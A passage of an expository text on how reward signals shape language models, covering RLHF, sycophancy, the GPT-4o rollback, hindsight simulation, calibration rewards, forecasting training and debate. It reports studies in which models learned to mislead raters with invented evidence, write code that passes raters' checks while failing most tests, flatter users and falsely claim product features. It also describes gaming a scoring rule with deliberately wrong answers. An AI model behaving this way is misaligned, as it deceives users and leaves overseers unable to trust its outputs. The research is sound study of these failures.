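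### Which questions the procedure can't reach

The tournament questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, but an expert forecasting the effects of a new constitution may have to wait 20 years to learn whether the forecast was right. The organiser can ask about earlier signs, such as whether the next election is on time, but a good record on those is only indirect evidence of accuracy over the long run, as the economists' forecasts showed.

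No outcome can show who is right about a moral question. Two people who disagree about capital punishment can forecast whether murders will rise after a state abolishes it. One may turn out to know much more about crime, but that doesn't give them any extra authority on whether the state should execute murderers.

Even among questions that do resolve, experts may choose the ones likely to make them look good. The Good Judgment Project gave people who skipped a question the median score of their group or team, so they gained nothing by avoiding questions that everyone found hard. In a workplace, having someone else choose the questions is safer. That person should also record which answer each expert hopes is true, because an overall score can hide a bias toward that answer.

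## Training a model on people's approval, before or after the outcome is known

Forecasters in a tournament get their scores after the event, but developers have often scored a language model's answers as soon as somebody has read them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores to train the language model. This is an approval reward, because the score depends on a person's preference or a model's prediction of it.

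Training on approval works well when raters can check what they read. But checking takes time, and some facts aren't available yet. Someone who asks which laptop to buy can't know how they will feel about it in six months. The rater then has to judge the answer by how convincing it is, as a commentator's audience does, so the model is learning in an argumentative domain even if the question has a definite answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references. Raters can't tell whether an answer is well sourced or only looks that way unless they look up the sources, and they usually skip that slow step.

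### More persuasive but no more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with human raters. One model, Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Another, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve set problems. Each had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards.

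The researchers tried two rewards based on approval for the reading questions. One reward model predicted the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that raters mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

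People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
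|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, raters approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so raters judged the same set of questions each time.

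The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, Llama 2's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through, which gave the mistake away. After training, its arguments supported the wrong answer consistently and used more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the slips that raters look for first. In one case, the program from before training passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a rater wrote. The later program passed only 27% but passed every test the rater wrote.

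To test whether the training signal was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the approval rewards. But because the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, raters often found the arguments about the passages unconvincing and said they were unsure.

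The comparison is good evidence that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, made the models more misleading. It doesn't show how often careful readers would be misled, because the raters had only a few minutes. The programming result differs slightly from the others because its reward was a weak check of the program, which only resembled human approval.

### When approval favours agreement

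Wen and colleagues' models had to persuade raters who had no stake in the answer. Users often have a stake, and a model can please them by agreeing with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes such agreement more common.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it a fraction p of the time before training. Training makes each possible answer more or less likely according to its reward. In the idealised version, it multiplies the answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If A is the average weight of the agreeing answers and C the average weight of the correcting ones, then:

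Share that agree after training = pA / (pA + (1 − p)C)

If 40% of a model's answers agree with the user before training, giving those answers three times the weight of the others raises the share to 67%. Giving them a third of the weight lowers it to 18%. So the same reward can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which kind of answer raters prefer for that question. Training has less flattery to amplify when the model already knows the answer. If only 1% of its answers agreed with the user, tripling their weight would raise the share to just 3%.

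Shapira and colleagues then examined real reward models. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They next had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased flattery on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

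In these results, the approval-based reward favoured correcting the user over flattering them on most of the questions. But training makes the model worse on a large minority of questions, which a developer who looks only at the average could miss.

### What user ratings did to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

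OpenAI had trained the model on several signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

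OpenAI's tests before release also failed to stop the update. Most of its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the company had just added to the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a problem with those ratings.

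This episode is weaker evidence about cause than Wen and colleagues' experiment, because OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery grows most when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person shares whatever mistake the question contains. Thumbs ratings might be especially prone to this problem because they come from the user who asked.

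Public ratings are also a form of selective feedback. In one coding assistant that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined, users rated only about 0.6% of conversation turns. Users may also reward flattery without recognising it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that flattery made users trust the models more.

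Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting the user. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But when the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to 360 risky prompts, the share of harmful replies neither rose nor fell much. Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may offset the pull of raw approval.

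### Asking for the rating after the outcome

If raters approve of bad advice because they can't see where it leads, one remedy is to ask them after the outcome is known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect ratings would be wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the consequences instead, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

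Their main test was set in an imaginary shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The adviser is a language model that can see a table of each product's features, though the table leaves some unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask.

In training, the adviser first answers the customer's questions. The customer, played by another language model, then picks one of the products or decides to buy nothing. A simulator, also a language model, generates the consequence, such as the customer getting the television home and finding that it isn't 8K. The simulated customer then rates the service after seeing both the conversation and the consequence. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of these encounters and used them to reward the adviser for the kind of service that customers preferred. For comparison,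 they also ran the ordinary method, in which the customer rates the service before learning the consequence.

Liang and colleagues used a score called true utility to measure how customers really fared. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

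Suppose the table doesn't give the resolution of the cheapest television, and 30% of such sets turn out to be 8K. Buying one scores 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, so the average score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If an adviser falsely claims to know that the set is 8K, the customer expects a score of 1 and gives a good rating on the spot. If the adviser admits not knowing, the customer has nothing to buy and scores 0. Ratings given after the outcome is known should therefore favour honesty, because the false claim leads to a lower score on average.

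### Why the simulator must not hear the advice

Simulating the outcome works only if what the adviser says can't influence the result. If the simulator read the conversation, it might treat the adviser's claim as true and report that the customer enjoyed an 8K picture. The false claim would then get a good rating even in hindsight, and the adviser would learn to mislead the simulator as it had learned to mislead the customer.

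Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two expected values. With an immediate rating, the customer averages over the outcomes they believe are likely, and the adviser's words can change those beliefs. With hindsight, the average is over the outcomes the simulator predicts. Developers can keep the adviser's words from influencing those predictions by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The advice then affects the outcome, as it should, only through what the customer chooses to do.

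### What customers gained

The table gives results for Llama 2 in the shop. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| When customers gave the rating | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate approval went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. By the end, customers were almost perfectly satisfied with an adviser that left them much worse off than if they had bought nothing. The adviser trained on approval given after the outcome was known left customers better off than if they had bought nothing, though its true utility of 0.18 was still far from the best possible score. A company that tracked only satisfaction would have chosen the first adviser. A second training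 method gave similar results, as did tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

The customers in these tests were language models, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person went through one shopping scenario with an adviser based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained in one of the two ways. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, then again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

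| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two advisers nearly the same. With the adviser trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they actually did, but with the other adviser it did. People's first impressions became more informative once training stopped rewarding the adviser for giving false hope.

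Training on immediate ratings seems to have changed the models' claims more than their beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested the shop advisers on cases where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. After training, Llama 3 claimed that the feature was present in 84.5% of the cases with no entry, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of the cases where the table listed it as absent, up from 11.8%. The model's beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims.

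That makes the adviser more like a salesperson who doesn't care whether a claim is true than like Kunda's motivated reasoners, who end up believing what suits them. The distinction matters because if the knowledge is still there, a better training signal may bring it out. But a multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of what a model believes.

The effects extended somewhat beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues gave the models general tests of truthfulness without further training. On the question-answering items in HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented information, the original Llama 3 was right 57% of the time, the version trained on immediate ratings 50%, and the hindsight version 58%. On a set of tests for invented information from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the three averaged 44%, 43% and 50%. Flattery changed little: the original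 model shifted its answers to suit a user's stated preference 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight. A model that has learned to be honest about products may therefore still tell users what they want to hear on other subjects.

### Wrong simulators and hidden harms

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is tolerable because its errors don't depend on what the adviser says and the adviser gains nothing by trying to distort them. Their test with the much smaller simulator supports this, since true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

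The argument covers errors that the adviser might otherwise exploit through what it says, but not a simulator that is consistently too optimistic. Suppose the simulator assumes that 70% of televisions with no listed resolution are 8K, when the true figure is 30%. Buying one then appears to be worth 0.4 instead of −0.4, so the adviser who makes the false claim again gets better ratings than the honest one. The shop was also easy to simulate, because the outcome depended mainly on whether a product had a particular feature. It is much harder to simulate whether someone will be glad they left their job, and a simulator trained on the same text as the adviser may share its misconceptions.

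Outcomes can also give incomplete information. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an adviser who wrongly put them off a good product would have looked no worse in hindsight. Employers face the same problem when they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Liang and colleagues tried giving simulated customers the full facts about their options, which addresses the problem in a shop but is seldom possible elsewhere.

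Some people never discover that an answer has harmed them. In some conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it. The share of thumbs-up ratings in these conversations was well below average. In other conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. Most of these users still held the beliefs, and the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average. Asking people for ratings later helps only if they have since learned something that would change their minds.

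The alternative to simulation is to collect later ratings from real users. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, then again when they opened an email on a related subject. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. One participant had confidently told coworkers about a workplace policy based on an answer from ChatGPT, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Trust changed for 40 of the 71 answers that were rated both times, and it fell for 32 of those 40.

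We would expect that if immediate ratings are too generous, but only eight people took part, and more than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean. The researchers didn't train a model on the later ratings, so we don't know whether real hindsight would work as well as the simulated kind.

### Whether larger models flatter more

All the advisers in these experiments were small models, and a more capable model might respond differently to the same reward. It could be better at noticing that a user is wrong, or at finding a pleasing way to agree.

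According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the first large set of tests found more flattery in bigger models, which more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Recent tests on questions with a correct answer mostly show the opposite. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models kept to correct answers more reliably when a user stated a wrong opinion, although every model sometimes gave in. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), which used medical questions, found that flattery fell clearly with size in the Qwen 3 family (1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters) but less clearly in the Llama 3 family.

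In one much-cited kind of exception, a stronger model follows a wrong hint more often than a weaker one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that on 100 hard arithmetic problems with a wrong hint, GPT-3.5 never gave the hinted answer, while the far stronger GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) interprets the same pattern as a sign that rationalizing takes skill, because a weak model can't construct a plausible route to the wrong number. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 did follow the hint 24% to 32% of the time.

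The eight failures don't fit that interpretation well. In these cases, GPT-5.1's working reached the right answer and identified the hint as wrong, but its final answer was still the hinted number. The working contained no clever argument for the wrong answer, and a reader could have seen the mistake. GPT-5.1 was also right on 76% of the problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5, so the hints did little to reduce its advantage.

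*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models on advice and found that every one gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it, and that newer models were no better than those from 2024. Release date is only a rough guide to capability, and developers' training methods changed over the same period. Still, Shapira and colleagues' formula would lead us to expect this contrast between advice and factual questions. A larger model is more often sure of a fact, which leaves little agreement for an approval reward to amplify. Greater knowledge gives less protection when a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, because the model can write a reasonable case for either answer and the user will probably prefer one of them.

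## Rewarding a model for correct answers and accurate confidence

When software can check an answer, developers can score it without relying on human approval. In mathematics and programming, they usually use an outcome reward, which is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when trained with this kind of reward, and they misled raters less than the models trained on approval did. But the reward depends only on the answer, so a model can learn to be right more often without learning when it is likely to be wrong.

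### Why a confident guess costs nothing

Rewarding correct answers builds skill. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems several times, changing only the reward each time. Rewards based on the answer key raised its accuracy on 500 new problems from 72.2% to 76.9%. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

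A model that doesn't know the answer still earns more by guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The guess earns the same whether the model presents it as a guess or as a fact, so training doesn't discourage false certainty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The correctness reward raised its accuracy from 40% to 63%. When asked to state its confidence in each answer, the model had an expected calibration error of 0.37. This equals the share of answers that were wrong, as would happen if the model claimed to be certain every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

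Calibration error on these questions was even higher before training, at 0.53, because the model was nearly as confident but was right less often. Calibration improved only because accuracy rose a little more than confidence did. On six other sets of questions, where training hardly changed accuracy, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a small change to the reward, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model has to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the software subtracts the squared gap between that confidence and the result, as in the Brier score:

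Reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

Suppose a model answers 60% of a certain kind of question correctly. If it states 60% confidence, its reward is 0.84 for each right answer and −0.36 for each wrong one, an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, its reward is 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, an average of 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases.

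The new term might seem to encourage sabotage, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt under four rewards.

| Reward | Honest attempt (states 60%) | Overconfident attempt (states 100%) | Deliberately wrong answer (states 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
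| Squared gap only | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared gap (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | Unlimited loss | 0 |

The trick works best if the reward covers only calibration, a danger Damani and colleagues identify in earlier methods. It doesn't work under RLCR. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

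Not every proper scoring rule has this property. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The honest model's average reward is then 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer would earn a higher reward. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The squared-gap penalty can never exceed 1, the reward for a right answer, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

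### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues created real uncertainty by removing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions. The model reasoned about each question, gave an answer, analysed how sure it should be and stated its confidence. The researchers then compared this model with the one trained on correctness alone.

| | Correctness reward | RLCR |
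|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error on the trained task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Average accuracy on six new tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error on the new tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR also improved discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance was 50% under the correctness reward. Under RLCR it was 69% on the trained task and 68% on the new ones. In a separate run on mathematics problems, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy.

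The reward for accurate confidence improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on the original task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

An error of 0.21 on new tasks is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, much as Friedman's security officials overrated both sides of a comparison.

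### Mixed results from later attempts

Later researchers have more often confirmed RLCR's gain in calibration than the claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 but also reduced accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. With a Llama model of about 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. These results don't contradict the mathematical argument, which applies to the best possible behaviour under the reward, not to what limited training will produce.

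Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and penalises it for high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and further improved its calibration. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes another approach, DCPO, which applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence.

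A more basic problem is that training can reinforce only the answers and confidence levels that a model already produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three models before any calibration training and found that the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. A model that almost never states 30% confidence has almost no chance to learn when that would earn a higher reward.

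When Wang and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier set, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had mostly learned a better average level of confidence, as people seem to have done in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training.

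*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt that failed altogether, in several runs with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, so the failure shows that the method needs care but doesn't rule it out.

Wang and colleagues first have the model practice using the whole range of confidence levels. The model attempts each question 50 times, and their software sets a target confidence for each attempt halfway between the overall success rate and that attempt's own result. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, which still averages 60%. The model then learns from an equal number of examples at each confidence level, but copies the reasoning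 only from right answers. Starting with this practice improved calibration and discrimination under all five reward methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

A single confidence figure also doesn't show what other answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. For a feverish patient coughing blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40% and pneumonia 30%. On a set of medical cases, this method found more of the correct diagnoses than sampling three separate answers, but its first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

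### How training software can erase a penalty

Some users would prefer no answer to an unreliable one. A developer can let the user set a target, such as 90%, and train the model to answer only when its chance of being right is higher than that. With a target of t, a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). At a 90% target, a wrong answer scores −9, so answering scores better than declining on average only if the model's chance of being right is above 90%.

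An earlier attempt at this failed because the model behaved the same way whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training software. The usual method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

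Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At a 50% target the rewards are 1 and −1, and at a 90% target they are 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, the scores are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn from the heavier penalty that the targets differ.

The researchers removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating the rest of the training. As the user's accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still nine points below the 90% target.

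### Training on real events

A model's training is most like a weather forecaster's when the model gives probabilities for real events and is scored once the outcomes are known. The logarithmic score is safe here because the question fixes the event and the model chooses only a probability, so it can't replace its answer with one that is certain to be wrong.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events in the news. They collected news articles up to a cutoff date and used them to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A second model, which could read later articles, determined each outcome, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, scoring its forecasts with the logarithmic rule. They limited its probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%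 so that no mistake could produce an unlimited penalty.

Such training is useless if the model can find out the answer. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguishes two kinds of leak: material the model reads may contain later news, or its original training text may include the outcome. According to Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, both kinds had inflated early reports that models could forecast nearly as well as experts.

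Turtel and colleagues used only articles dated before the cutoff, to keep the articles from revealing the outcomes. They also used only events that happened after the model's original training text ended, to keep the model from having already learned the outcomes. Writing the questions from earlier articles also helps, because a question written with hindsight can give away the answer through its choice of topic.

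They tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website, all from a later period than the training questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. Before this training, the model did barely better than someone who always says 50%. A model seven times larger, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. The researchers had an interest in the result because their company offers a platform for generating this kind of training data, but they have released the data and the trained model so others can check their work.

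### Forecasting live and over time

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask before anyone knows the answer. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to do this. Every evening it took 500 new questions from 72 websites, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes and trained the models on their Brier scores. Over eight days, three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

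This training resembles a rain forecaster's work, but the feedback was incomplete. About 36% of the questions had no available outcome the next evening, and the system dropped them. Some of these events had been postponed or cancelled, so the models may have learned too little about plans that fall through. The models could also visit prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Some of the improvement could have come from learning to look up what other people thought.

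Most important events unfold over more than a day, so in *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, searching an archive limited to news available by each date. After training on 1,028 events, the model, GLM-4.5-Air, improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and spreading probability evenly over the possible answers earned 0.771. On a second set of questions, the model's score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

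Training on one date per event produced a smaller gain, to 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and smallest for those made in the last three days. Economists are most overconfident in their distant forecasts, so it is encouraging that practice at such forecasts seems to help a model.

### The drift toward 0% and 100%

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, over many events, but each event happens only once. If an event had a 60% chance and did happen, a forecast of 100% scores better than one of 60% every time training returns to it. A model that sees the same events often enough can therefore raise its score by pushing its probabilities to the extremes, and will then be overconfident about new events. Lee and colleagues warn of this and suggest stopping the training early or using far more events.

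A compromise from earlier research used market prices to limit how far the model should move. If the market price implied a 60% chance of an event and it happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. This keeps forecasts moderate, but tying them to the market price makes it harder for the model to do better than the market.

The division step in GRPO can also cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without it. With the division, the probabilities became too extreme and the Brier score steadily worsened, while accuracy stayed about the same.

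### Reasoning that only justifies the outcome

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. Suppose a model attempts the same question four times and forecasts 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The 90% forecast gets the best score, so training strengthens all the reasoning that led to it, even if that reasoning ignored all the evidence against the event. The supervising doctors made a similar mistake when they gave residents better marks if the patient did well.

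Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting is more exposed to this problem than mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by unsound steps. The error should correct itself over many similar events, because if such events happen only 60% of the time, one-sided reasoning will lead to heavy penalties in the other 40%. But some important events, such as presidential elections, have few close parallels, so the error may never be corrected.

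Ye and colleagues found some evidence that training can improve how a model searches for information as well as the probability it states. They gave other models, which could not search for themselves, the articles that their model had found before and after training. These models forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, improving their Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016.

However, most of the improvement came from elsewhere. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and it was still ahead by 0.035 when neither had any articles. Part of what it learned was therefore better default probabilities, which don't depend on weighing the evidence for a particular case. Readers also can't tell from a sensible explanation how the model reached its forecast because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a model's conclusions may not follow from the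 steps it has written down.

Lee and colleagues suggest having another model score the reasoning, or asking related questions whose answers depend on the same causes. The first remedy goes back to rewarding approval, so the model may learn to write whatever the judging model scores highly. The second seems safer, because many related answers can be checked against actual outcomes. For instance, a model that forecasts an election could also be required to forecast next month's polls.

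### How models compare with the best human forecasters

Models have improved quickly at forecasting. In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than answering 50% to every question, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds new questions, compared models with people in the summer of 2024. Lee and colleagues report that the combined forecasts of superforecasters were the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model. That model had seen the crowd's forecasts for some questions. Without them, the best model score was 0.136, according to *Foresight Arena*.

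Those models are now more than two years old. On the more recent events that Ye and colleagues used, from March to May 2026, the prediction market still outperformed every model they tested. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on average gave the outcome that happened only about 70% of the probability that the market gave it. The figure was 67% for their trained model and 48% for the same model before training.

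The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they could read only a news archive, while traders could use any information they had. The market price also isn't a purely human forecast, since traders can consult models. None of the models in these comparisons is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show whether today's best models have caught up with the best human forecasters.

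## Training and testing a model where no answer can be checked

The forecasting models learned because their probabilities could be compared with what eventually happened. Some questions have no outcome that would settle them, such as whether a doctor should tell a frightened patient the whole truth, whether a rule against vehicles in a park covers an electric wheelchair, or how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth.

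When no one can check the answers to a question, a developer training a model on it has to reward something other than correctness. The main candidates are earning a favorable verdict from a judge who has heard both sides, giving the same answer when irrelevant details change, and being honest about the model's own faults. We would expect someone with good judgment to do all three, but a model can learn to do them without having good judgment.

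### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models that know more than their supervisors. Each model argues only one side, and its opponent acts as the critic that Mercier and Sperber think reasoning needs. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

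Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. They usually compare it with advice from a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o argued with each other or one copy argued alone, and the participants could ask questions.

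Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The single adviser did the most harm when it argued against someone who was already right, and only 49% of those judgments stayed right. Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. That is still a poor score, since people who were right 70% of the time would have scored about 0.21 by stating 70% confidence every time.

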